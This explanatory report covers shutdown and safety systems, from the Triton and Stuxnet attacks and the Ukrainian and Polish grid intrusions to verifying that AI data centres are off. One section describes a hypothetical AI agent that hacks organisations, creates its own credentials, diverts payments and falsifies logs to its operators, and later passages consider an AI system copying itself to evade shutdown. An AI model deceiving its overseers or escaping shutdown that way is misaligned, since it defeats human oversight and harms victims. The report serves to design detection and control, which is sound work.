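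Engineers still have to load new programs into the safety system. If they cannot use the network, they bring the programs in on a laptop or memory stick, which can also carry malware. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, could cross gaps between networks on removable drives. The FBI advises staff to scan every disk and drive before using it. A one-way link also blocks genuine stop orders, so anyone who needs to stop the plant from elsewhere must have another path, such as a telephone call to an operator on site or a wire that can carry only a stop signal.

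A key switch protects a controller only if staff turn it back from program mode. The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. The Saudi plant already had such alerts, but its operators had learned to ignore them. Turning the keys back after the malware was in place would not have helped, because CISA found that the malware carried out commands regardless of the key's position. A full restart would have cleared it from the controller's memory, but Rhysider notes that safety controllers often run for more than ten years without one. A switch that physically broke the connection to the workstation would also block later commands, though staff could leave that switch in the wrong position too.

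The FBI also advises owners never to connect the engineering workstation to any network except the safety system's own. Checks inside the controller can't replace this isolation. A controller can hold a list of the computers allowed to contact it, and newer models also check a digital signature on each program. But the workstation is on the list and stores the certificates for signing programs, so CISA warns that an intruder who controls the workstation can get past both checks. The drawbacks of isolation are that someone has to be on site for every change and the manufacturer can't diagnose faults remotely.

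Miller and colleagues recommend that defenders pay more attention to the ordinary computers that attackers pass through on the way to their target. Attackers tend to leave many traces there, and good tools for finding them already exist. At the Saudi plant, defenders watching those computers would have had almost a year to notice the intruders before they reached the safety system.

### Different equipment and plain wires

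The Triton malware worked on one model of controller running a narrow range of software versions. CISA found that newer controllers from the same manufacturer would have required another version of the malware, because they use a different kind of processor. A second safety controller of another make, with its own workstation, would have forced the intruders to do much of their work twice.

Experts disagree about how much work that is. Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, described the attackers as having "unlimited resources". Carcano's team concluded that any motivated hacker with some knowledge of industrial systems could build something similar. They found much of the software and documentation free online, and put the price of this kind of equipment at $5,000 to $10,000. They also had the original malware to learn from, so their estimate applies better to an imitator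 than to the inventors. If it is roughly right, a second brand of controller would delay a government's hackers but probably not stop them. The owner would also have to pay for two sets of spare parts and training, and technicians would have more opportunities to confuse the two kinds of equipment.

A hardwired trip is a shutdown circuit with no software, made of wires, switches and relays (electromagnetic switches). For the pump, current could flow through a thermostat on the bearing and a red button on the wall to a coil that holds the power switch closed. The coil loses its current if the thermostat opens, someone presses the button or the wire breaks, and a spring then opens the power switch. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip. The circuit does not receive commands, so an intruder on the network cannot forge one.

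Jeffries and colleagues recommend relay circuits for this reason, along with physical protection such as pressure relief valves and dikes that contain spills. They say these layers can allow an owner to accept the risk of running the plant while repairing a compromised safety system.

Relays suit simple conditions, such as one temperature above one limit. A long shutdown sequence might need hundreds of them, and changing it could mean rewiring a cabinet. Their contacts can also weld together without anyone noticing, so staff have to test them, and anyone who can open the cabinet can bypass the circuit with a short piece of wire. Some trips look hardwired but depend on software. For example, a red button may only signal a programmable controller, and the pump then stops only if the controller's software works. The networked protective relays in power systems are very different devices from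 these simple switches, despite the shared name.

### The rules for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in requiring separation. Under the General Design Criteria, which the United States adopted in 1971, a reactor's protection system must still meet all its reliability, redundancy and independence requirements after a single failure in the control system. The criteria also require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles. One uses control rods, and in many reactors the other adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

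A 1983 incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed why a backup shutdown method should work on a different principle. Two identical circuit breakers should have opened on an automatic signal and let the control rods drop, but both stuck. The operators then used the manual trip, which worked a different mechanism in the same breakers, and the reactor shut down. The following year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered reactor owners to install backup equipment, independent of the normal trip system and different in design, in case a reactor failed to shut down.

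The commission applied similar reasoning to computers. Under its 1993 policy, applicants had to analyse what would happen if one software error disabled every channel of a protection system. If the plant would lose a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different means of performing it. The control room also needed manual controls that did not depend on the safety computers. The commission's 2010 cybersecurity guidance included a model design in which data can leave the most protected networks but cannot enter them.

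Even this industry does not always require a second, different system. In 2023 the commission relaxed its policy on software failures, allowing applicants to use risk analysis to justify other measures.

### The case for combining control and safety

Outside the nuclear industry, many owners are connecting their control and safety systems more closely. LOGIIC (2021), a joint project of the oil and gas industry and the US Department of Homeland Security, calls a plant "integrated" if its safety system has a direct network connection, and "interfaced" if other computers reach the safety system through an interface on the ordinary control system.

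AIChE's *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats* (2023), a presentation to chemical engineers, lists the usual arguments for integration: better communication, lower engineering costs, and a system that is simpler to operate and maintain. It adds that several important standards have relaxed their restrictions on integration, provided the owner can ensure that it does not compromise safety.

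There are also safety arguments for combining the two systems. If one system collects diagnostic data from all the equipment, staff may learn about a stuck valve within minutes instead of at the next annual test. Finding faults sooner reduces the chance of a missed shutdown. Technicians also have fewer cables and converters to connect by hand, so they have fewer chances to make wiring mistakes.

Critics reply that intruders can use the same connections. In the earlier Cyber LOPA example, whose figures are all illustrative, an intruder who had taken over the ordinary controls had a one in ten chance of reaching the safety system. If integration made that certain, the probability of an attack compromising the safety system would rise from 0.0033 to 0.033. The higher figure is more than six times the total failure probability allowed for the reactor in that example.

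Tests give the critics some support. According to a summary in ISA's *Building a Resilient World*, LOGIIC's work in 2020 pointed to a "pervasive industry-wide security problem in safety systems". Some owners have drawn the same conclusion. *Managing Your Risk*, a white paper from Siemens, which makes industrial controllers, describes a trend towards justifying physical separation as a way to improve security.

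A separate shutdown system can keep some of the benefits of integration. Diagnostic data only have to travel outwards, so a one-way link can carry them. Staff can find most wiring mistakes in a separate trip circuit by testing it, whereas an open network path may go unnoticed until an intruder uses it. Cost is the strongest remaining argument for integration, particularly at small sites where the worst accident would injure nobody. At a plant like the Saudi refinery, the owner could integrate most of the safety functions and still put a hardwired trip or a relief valve on the equipment whose failure could kill people.

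## False readings and the proof that a system is off

A relief valve or a thermostat wired to a switch responds directly to pressure or temperature. Most other shutdowns depend on readings that pass through computers and on people who trust those readings. If the readings are false, nobody gives the order to stop, even though the switch works. People also rely on readings after a shutdown to confirm that the machine is off.

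Operators can lose sight of a machine, receive false data about it, or lose the ability to command it. If the cooling pump's temperature display goes blank, operators know the reading is missing and can send someone to check the bearing. If the display shows 50°C while the bearing is at 120°C, they have no reason to check. If the display is right but the stop command has no effect, they can at least try to cut the power another way. In the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, operators could see on their screens that intruders were opening breakers, but could not stop them.

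False data is usually the most dangerous of these for a shutdown, because nobody knows a shutdown is needed. An attacker can also block commands in case someone becomes suspicious. The Stuxnet malware both falsified data and blocked commands.

### The attack on the centrifuges' protection

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 to 2010. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported from interviews with unnamed officials that the United States and Israel had developed it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the attackers relied on engineers and maintenance workers to bring the malware in on memory sticks, often unknowingly.

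The centrifuges at Natanz were metal tubes that spun uranium gas at very high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. The design was old and the machines often broke. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains how the plant kept running anyway. When a sensor detected vibration in a centrifuge, fast-acting valves isolated it from the others so that technicians could replace it. Isolating several machines raised the gas pressure in those around them, so Iran also fitted exhaust valves to release the excess.

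The earlier version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the plant. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that someone had submitted it to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, years before anyone understood it. The attack had five stages:

1. The malware waited, for about a month in some cases, until the plant was running steadily.
2. It recorded the sensor readings for 21 seconds.
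3. It replayed those 21 seconds in a loop, so the screens and alarm software showed normal operation.
4. It closed the isolation valves on most of the centrifuges while gas kept flowing in, which raised the pressure in the rest.
5. After two hours at most, it ended the attack, restored normal operation and waited for another opportunity.

The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the false readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. Symantec, the security company where McDonald and colleagues worked, found that the malware also prevented operators from changing the valve settings. The exhaust valves had separate pressure controllers that should have opened them. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that these controllers read any pressure as normal and left the valves closed.

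Analysts disagree about the purpose of one group of valves. Symantec thought they were shut-offs between stages of the cascade, but the Langner Group argues, based on control room footage, that most were for pressure relief.

The attackers could probably have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Langner concludes that they avoided this because the cause would have been easy to find, and that they wanted the machines to wear out early and the engineers to blame themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that one attack could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18% of them, if the centrifuges where the gas entered survived. Up to 20% of the plant's centrifuges crashed in its first phase, but the institute notes that incompetent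 operation could also explain this.

### The later attack on rotor speed

In 2009 a new version of Stuxnet took over the drives that set the speed of the rotors, instead of the valves. It raised the speed by about a third for 15 minutes. About a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing the rotors almost to a stop and bringing them back up, which forced them through speeds at which they vibrate and may break.

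Langner found that only the earlier version of the malware replayed old readings, though many accounts, including Aanonsen (2025) in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describe a replay during the speed attack. The later version, which carried out the speed attack, suspended the plant's control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal value, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. A test of whether the control program was still updating its data could have exposed the speed attack, but not the earlier replay, during which the program continued to run.

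The speed attack left other evidence. Langner says experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up if they had taken off their ear protection. The attack also did not disable the cascade protection system, so the valves could still isolate broken machines. According to Sanger, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

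Stuxnet itself had no dependable off switch. Langner found that the attackers could not remove it from infected controllers, and they lost contact with it in August 2010 when Iran blocked its control servers. By then it had infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Sanger's sources blamed this spread on a programming error that let the malware move from a controller to an engineer's laptop. Langner disagrees because infected controllers did not contain the part of the malware that spread, and he thinks contractors carried it to their other clients.

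### How much damage it did

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the centrifuges directly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used those counts to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. In one section of the plant, inspectors found 11 of 18 cascades disconnected. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not rule out manufacturing faults or confirm that the plant used the type of drive the malware targeted.

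Sanger also reports the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but dates it to the summer of 2010, at least half a year later. The inspectors' counts give little support for a second loss on that scale. Between late May and late August 2010, the number of cascades enriching uranium or ready to do so fell from 31 to 29, or by 328 centrifuges. A short outage between the two counts would not show up in them, so the reports may describe separate events. Alternatively, Sanger's sources may have had the date wrong.

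Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary even more. The security company Kaspersky suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* The officials Sanger cites put it at 18 months to two years, and Langner estimated two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) finds the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran, which became more careful about security while other countries believed its programme was in trouble.

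The production figures support the sceptics. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same three months that the centrifuges were failing. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms. By Langner's count, Iran also had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010. Output might have grown faster without the attack, and Sanger told WGBH (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built much better machines. But the official estimate comes from the government that ran the operation, and no published data support a delay of two years.

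### An AI agent that falsifies its logs

An AI system could also deceive its operators about what it is doing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on whether US authorities could cut off an AI system's electricity, describes a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

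To catch the agent, someone would need records that it did not write and could not alter. The data centre's network equipment would probably record connections to hundreds of organisations. These might not look suspicious at first, since a firm that sells cyber operations has legitimate reasons to contact many outside networks, but comparing them with the firm's client list would show which organisations were not clients.

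Invoices could also help. The agent creates its extra credentials under the firm's billing account, so any computing it rents that way should appear on the bill. The firm's bank statements might also show payments from organisations that never signed a contract. If the agent sent the money elsewhere, the payments would appear only in the victims' accounts. An agent with access to the firm's email and accounting software could alter these records, so an employee would have to get them directly from the provider and the bank. Monthly statements might still come too late to prevent much of the harm.

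Physical signals would do worse, because a camera would show an ordinary server room and the rented machines would use electricity whether the agent was working for the firm or for itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell what kind of work a chip is doing from its power consumption alone. Power and heat are more useful for checking whether the machines are running at all.

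### Checking a data centre from outside

Scher and Thiergart ask how governments could check that a rival is keeping an agreement on AI, assuming the rival may spend billions of dollars on cheating. An outsider can use several of the methods they consider, along with heat measurements, to check that a data centre is off, but each method has gaps.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
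| Power from the grid | Whether the site is drawing electricity from the utility | Batteries and generators on site, or a few servers still running |
| Heat | Whether equipment is using electricity from any source | Small loads, or heat carried away in water; a building may also stay warm after a real shutdown |
| Cameras | Whether anyone moves chips, reconnects cables or starts a generator | Computation itself, and anything out of view; someone may also replay old footage |
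| Inspection | Whether the switches are open and the expected chips are present and idle | Chips that staff moved beforehand, or a restart after the inspectors leave |

A grid meter that reads zero does not by itself prove that a data centre is off. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued to run on backup power. Measuring heat helps to show whether computers are still running, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, whether it comes from the grid or a backup supply.

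A partial shutdown is harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart equate one megawatt with about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, so a 50-megawatt site could cut its consumption by 98% and still power 1,000 of them. The owner could explain the last megawatt as lighting, pumps and cooling. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the remaining chips might be enough to keep a dangerous system running.

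Inspectors can go inside and look, but they may not have time to examine everything. If a fraction f of the server racks is still running and inspectors open n racks at random, the probability that they miss every running one is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the racks are running, inspectors who open 100 racks have a 13% chance of finding none that are running. They would need to open about 228 to reduce that chance to 1%. Measuring the current on the cable that supplies each room would be quicker, if they can find all the cables.

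The site also has to stay off after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, perimeter controls and seals that show tampering, and they note that countries have accepted similar monitoring under nuclear weapons treaties. Inspectors should own the cameras and protect the video signal. Otherwise the site's staff could replay old footage of a quiet site, much as Stuxnet replayed normal sensor readings. These methods need no new technology, but they need the owner's consent or a government able to compel it.

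Even a thorough inspection covers only one site. An AI system may have copies elsewhere, and several scattered data centres may work together as one. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards. They expect searches for secret data centres to be unreliable because AI chips look much like other computers from a distance, though they may be reliable for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

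### Measurements an intruder cannot reach

Operators can guard against false readings with a few instruments that have no connection to the suspect network. A dial thermometer on a pump's bearing contains no software, and an electrician can clamp a handheld meter around a supply cable to see whether current is flowing, but someone has to go and read these instruments. Electronic sensors can also work if they have their own wiring and display. At Natanz, a second set of pressure sensors with a separate display could have shown the pressure rising while the main screens replayed earlier readings.

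Physical laws provide another check, because related measurements have to agree. If cooling water flows through a data centre at 10 kilograms a second and comes out 10°C warmer than it went in, it is carrying away

10 kg/s × 4.2 kJ/(kg·°C) × 10°C = 420 kW

where 4.2 kilojoules is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. If the power display has read zero for several hours, something is wrong. One of the instruments may be faulty, but 420 kilowatts is also enough to run about 420 H100s. An intruder who wanted to hide them would have to falsify the power, flow and temperature readings consistently.

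A similar check was possible at Natanz. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the plant should have used about ten units of uranium gas for each unit of enriched product. The IAEA's figures show that it used more than this for most of 2007 and again from late 2008. Stuxnet may have caused some of the excess, but the plant also had ordinary operating problems. Operators need to investigate a mismatch like this, but they can't identify its cause from the mismatch alone.

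Operators can also look for signs of a replay. Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly, and the same fluctuations should not recur exactly every 21 seconds. A more careful attacker could generate fresh fluctuations, so operators might make a small, unannounced adjustment, such as slowing a pump, and check whether the related readings change. The software that makes these comparisons has to run outside the suspect controller.

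Attackers can also falsify the calculations that engineers use for checks and safety limits. In April 2026 researchers described Fast16, malware that was in use in 2005. Paganini's *Fast16* (2026) tentatively links it to the United States. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), it silently changed the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, which could cause anything from failed research to wrecked equipment. If an engineer used such a result to set a pressure limit, the limit would be wrong even if the sensors were accurate. Repeating important calculations on an unconnected computer with different software would make such sabotage harder.

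### Stopping when the data cannot be trusted

Operators who discover that their readings are missing or contradictory have to decide whether to keep running. They can make this decision in advance by setting a rule that the machine stops if trusted data is unavailable for longer than a set time. The rule works well when readings disappear, but it works against false data only if an independent measurement contradicts it, because a convincing replay of earlier readings would otherwise be trusted.

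The rule also causes spurious trips. Suppose a sensor's data link fails once a month, for ten minutes each time. A machine that stops as soon as the data is lost will stop needlessly 12 times a year. If it has two such links and stops only when both are down, independent failures will stop it about once in 180 years. That figure leaves out common-cause failures and attacks. While one link is down, operators have nothing to compare the other's readings with, so they need to repair the failed link quickly.

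A delay costs less than a second link. A machine that waits 15 minutes before stopping will keep running through every 10-minute link failure. But Stuxnet's high-speed attack lasted only 15 minutes, so a rule with that delay would have stopped the centrifuges too late. The delay has to be shorter than the time the machine takes to become dangerous.

Like disconnection by default, the rule helps saboteurs, who may only have to make operators doubt their data. Sanger reports that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, which one official called an overreaction. Their caution reduced production, but they might have lost more machines if they had kept running with instruments they knew to be unreliable.

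The rule therefore makes most sense where a needless stop does little harm. A company that is training an AI model can usually resume from a saved copy and lose only some hours of computing. If a hospital depends on the system, its staff need another way to do the work before anyone adopts the rule.

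## Power systems, where switching off can itself be dangerous

Restarting a power grid is much harder than resuming an AI training run. When a grid stops, heating, water pumps and phone masts soon stop too, and engineers may need many hours to restore power. A grid as a whole is therefore safest when it keeps running, although operators sometimes switch off parts of it to save the rest.

### Supply, demand and frequency

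Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from second to second. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, shows whether supply matches demand. The frequency rises if demand drops suddenly, because the generators speed up, and falls if a power station fails, because the remaining generators slow down.

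Ghosh and Sadi (2025), in *Enhancing Grid Resilience for Giga-Watt Scale Data Centers*, use the standard equation for this effect. Without friction and automatic corrections, the frequency f changes at the rate

df/dt = f₀ΔP / (2HS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the surplus of generation over demand and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. H measures the generators' inertia, as the number of seconds for which the energy of their spinning could supply their full output.

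On a grid with 10,000 megawatts (MW) of running generators and an H of five seconds, the frequency begins to rise by 0.6 hertz a second if customers using 1,000 MW disconnect at once. Generators typically disconnect to protect themselves when the frequency is about two hertz from normal, so automatic controls have only a few seconds to reduce output. On a grid ten times as large, the same loss of demand raises the frequency a tenth as fast.

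A shortage can spread in the same way. Each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse for the others, so grids have relays that cut off blocks of customers before the frequency falls too far. Operators can also do this by hand. When power stations froze in Texas in February 2021, operators cut off millions of customers to prevent a total collapse. They later said the grid had been less than five minutes away from one. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold.

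Hospitals have generators, but these run only until their fuel runs out, and many patients who use ventilators at home have no generator. Nuclear reactors also need power for cooling after they stop, as Fukushima showed. Just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6% of the heat it produces at full power. A day later it produces around 0.5%, or 15 MW for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat.

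Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, is slow because most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators begin with the few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric plants, and use them to start the larger ones. They reconnect customers in small blocks because each block disturbs the balance between supply and demand. When Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after noon on April 28, 2025, Spain's operator took until about four the next morning to restore its transmission network, even with help from France and Morocco.

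### Breakers and the relays that control them

A tree touching a power line can cause a short circuit that draws many times the normal current, enough to melt conductors or set a transformer on fire. Protective relays on the line detect the fault and open the circuit breakers, usually in less than a tenth of a second. The relays perform the detect, decide and order steps of a shutdown chain, and the breakers act.

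An intruder who opens breakers causes a spurious trip. Customers lose power immediately, but the equipment is intact, and a technician can often restore the supply by closing the breakers again. If the intruder disables the relays instead, this sets up a failure on demand. Power stays on, and operators may notice nothing until the next short circuit, which could destroy equipment that the relays should have protected.

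That damage could last far longer than the blackout. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that average waiting times for them roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. An attacker could also combine the two methods by opening breakers and then disabling the relays, so that operators restore power to unprotected equipment.

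### From a test generator to the Ukrainian blackouts

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that an attacker could use a protective relay to destroy the machine it protects. In the Aurora test, they used a digital relay to disconnect a 2.25 MW diesel generator from the grid and reconnect it when the two were out of step. Each reconnection forced the heavy rotor abruptly back into step with the grid. Parts broke off, smoke poured out, and the generator was wrecked within about three minutes, though no customers lost power. The researchers had full access to a site they had prepared, so the test showed that such damage is possible, but not how easily an outsider could cause it. Manufacturers later sold separate protective devices that quickly isolate a generator if it falls out of step.

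The first publicly documented blackout caused by a cyberattack happened in Ukraine on December 23, 2015. Intruders opened breakers at three regional power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017, *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*). They had entered the companies' networks months earlier through deceptive emails, and had also broken into three other companies where no outage followed.

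To slow the response, the intruders also used the remote controls of one company's battery backups, shortly before the attack, to schedule a power cut to its servers. They switched off the backup for another company's telephone system in the same way. Automated calls flooded the phone lines, so customers could not report where the power was out. The intruders also damaged the devices that carried commands to substations. A backup supply that people can switch off over the network may therefore fail in the same attack as the system it supports.

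Operators disabled one administrator account, but the intruders continued with another. One company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. The companies then took their control systems offline and sent technicians to the substations to close breakers by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies had people who knew how to use them. The intruders had not damaged transformers or lines.

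On December 17, 2016, a second attack cut power from one transmission substation in Kyiv for just over an hour. Malware now known as Crashoverride or Industroyer sent the commands to the breakers largely on its own, whereas in 2015 the attackers had sent them manually. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, warned that the attackers had designed the malware to be adaptable to grids in other countries.

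The short outage may have been only the first stage of the attack. The malware included a tool to disable protective relays. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik believes the attackers expected operators to restore power quickly by hand, as they had in 2015. With the relays disabled, a surge at that moment could have damaged transmission equipment and extended the outage to months.

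The tool contained errors and failed to disable the relays, and the attackers reached fewer control devices than they had intended. Slowik explains why they targeted the relays when attacking the breakers alone would have caused a blackout, but he concedes that other protection might have prevented damage even if the tool had worked. Dragos had earlier suggested that the attack was more of a proof of concept. Either way, operators have good reason to check their relays before they restore power after an attack, even if the check prolongs the blackout.

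In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian responders and the security company ESET reported stopping an attack that used a new version of the 2016 malware. On October 10, intruders opened breakers at a substation and caused an outage, according to Mandiant, the security company that investigated. They used functions of the control system's own software, so a search for specialised malware would have missed that step. Two days later they erased data on the power company's office computers. Mandiant did not publish the outage's location, its duration or the number of customers affected. The outage coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power plants, which did far more damage to the grid that autumn.

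### The attacks on Poland in December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national cyber response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. A separate attack hit a smaller heat plant the same day, but investigators took more than three months to work out how it was done.

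At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the remote monitoring and control equipment. The farms kept generating power, but grid operators could no longer monitor them or send them commands. At two sites the intruders also disabled protective relays. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords, and the remote-access systems did not require a second proof of identity. CERT Polska found that even losing all the farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

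The operators temporarily could not order a shutdown or confirm that one had happened, although none was needed. If there had been too much wind power, they could not have reduced it from the control room and would have had to cut output elsewhere or send people to the sites.

At the large heat plant, the intruders had been stealing information for months before they tried to erase the plant's computers. Security software on those computers detected and blocked the malware. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The technical findings fit better with a serious threat to one city's heat supply, and they do not support the idea that the national grid narrowly escaped.

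The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to real harm. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, intruders stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 7 a.m. and locked the staff out with a password. Half an hour later the staff began to reset the controllers and reload their programs from backups, while the intruders were still in the network. Customers kept their heat and electricity. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, so investigators lost some of their evidence.

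The staff had first blamed a contractor doing maintenance, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. It found that the intruders had come from a wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator. Any device on that network could contact any other, so two otherwise unrelated sites shared a weakness that was hard to detect from either one.

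Analysts disagreed at first about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacks were formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026, but CERT Polska did not say in its later report who attacked the smaller plant.

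### When data centres leave the grid together

Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station. Clusters of data centres now create the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand, because hundreds of buildings may react to the same disturbance within seconds.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line in Virginia. The line's controls tried several times to restore it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that the relays cleared every short circuit correctly, each within 66 milliseconds. Yet data centres using about 1,500 MW disconnected themselves and switched to backup power.

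NERC traced most of the loss to a protective scheme inside the data centres. The scheme counts voltage dips and moves the building to its backup supply after a set number, typically three in a minute. The building then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. Each owner had a sensible reason to protect its computers, but so many had chosen similar rules that the grid lost them together, in a common-cause failure across separate companies.

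The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. The voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators brought it down. NERC concluded that this loss had posed no serious danger but that larger ones might. It recommended that grid operators study how much demand a fault could remove, obtain technical models of large customers and agree on how fast those customers may reconnect. If 1,260 MW of demand returned at once, the grid would suddenly be short of power.

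A larger loss followed two years later, on the morning of July 22, 2026, when a single line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. That raised the voltage, which led a second group using about 1,100 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes and avoided significant harm to reliability.

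This event is more worrying than the one in 2024 because the second group shows that one set of protective disconnections can trigger another. European investigators found that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal also spread this way, as rising voltage led generators to disconnect one after another. The Virginia grid stayed well short of a blackout, but PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add as much as 30,000 MW by 2030.

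### Computing workloads that disturb the grid

In Virginia, data centres reacted to trouble on the grid. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studied whether a customer could cause such trouble from inside a data centre by legally renting graphics processors (GPUs) and making their power use rise and fall rapidly in unison. The customer would not have to break into the data centre's controls or the grid's.

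A simulated local grid had a demand of 1 MW, a quarter of it from 1,000 GPUs and the rest from ordinary loads such as household appliances. When 90% of the power came from solar panels and similar sources, which connect to the grid through electronics and have no heavy spinning parts, the distortion of the current reached 46.8%, compared with the 13% allowed by the guideline used in the study. The simulated grid also became unstable, with growing oscillations. In practice, protective equipment might then disconnect the data centre, and the attacker would have caused a spurious trip for every other customer in the building.

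The researchers' physical test was much smaller, using six GPUs and some household appliances with a total demand of about 8 kilowatts and roughly 40% simulated solar power. The computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation. But the battery backup turned part of the disturbance into slower distortions that reached the supply side, and the ripple in the backup's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. The test confirmed that a workload can disturb the equipment that powers it, but it did not cause a blackout or involve a full-sized data centre.

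The simulation is a worst case because it assumes all 1,000 GPUs act in perfect unison, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to achieve. Its published formula also lets the GPUs' power demand fall below zero in part of each cycle, as if they were feeding electricity back into the grid, which real GPUs can't do. The model therefore probably overstates the disturbance.

The study's most dramatic result, the loss of 81% of demand in a model of the European grid, comes from a separate simulation. That simulation begins with a disturbance equal to 2% of the grid's total load, which would be several thousand megawatts. The result illustrates how a large failure might spread, but the study does not show that a customer with rented GPUs could start one.

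Data centres can reduce the risk with batteries or capacitors that smooth rapid changes, and with filters that keep distortion away from the grid. Monitoring is harder because standard power meters average their readings over periods too long to show fast fluctuations. In the study, sensors attached directly to the electrical equipment detected the attack much better than routine monitoring.

### Stopping a large AI site in stages

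The losses in Virginia give some idea of how an emergency shutdown of AI data centres would affect a grid. A large eastern grid survived the unplanned loss of 3,800 MW in July 2026, so it could probably survive the sudden loss of a single 1,000 MW site. An order to stop every large computing site in PJM's territory would remove about 10,000 MW, more than two and a half times the July loss, and no one knows whether the grid would survive that. Smaller grids have less margin, as the frequency equation shows.

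A staged shutdown would reduce the load gradually, but it would take time. Song and colleagues report that the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, limits changes in a large customer's demand to 10 MW a minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60 MW a minute. A 1,000 MW site would need 100 minutes to shut down under the first limit and about 17 under the second. Even 17 minutes may be too long if an AI system is copying itself to other machines. These limits are meant for normal operation, though, and a grid operator could waive them in an emergency.

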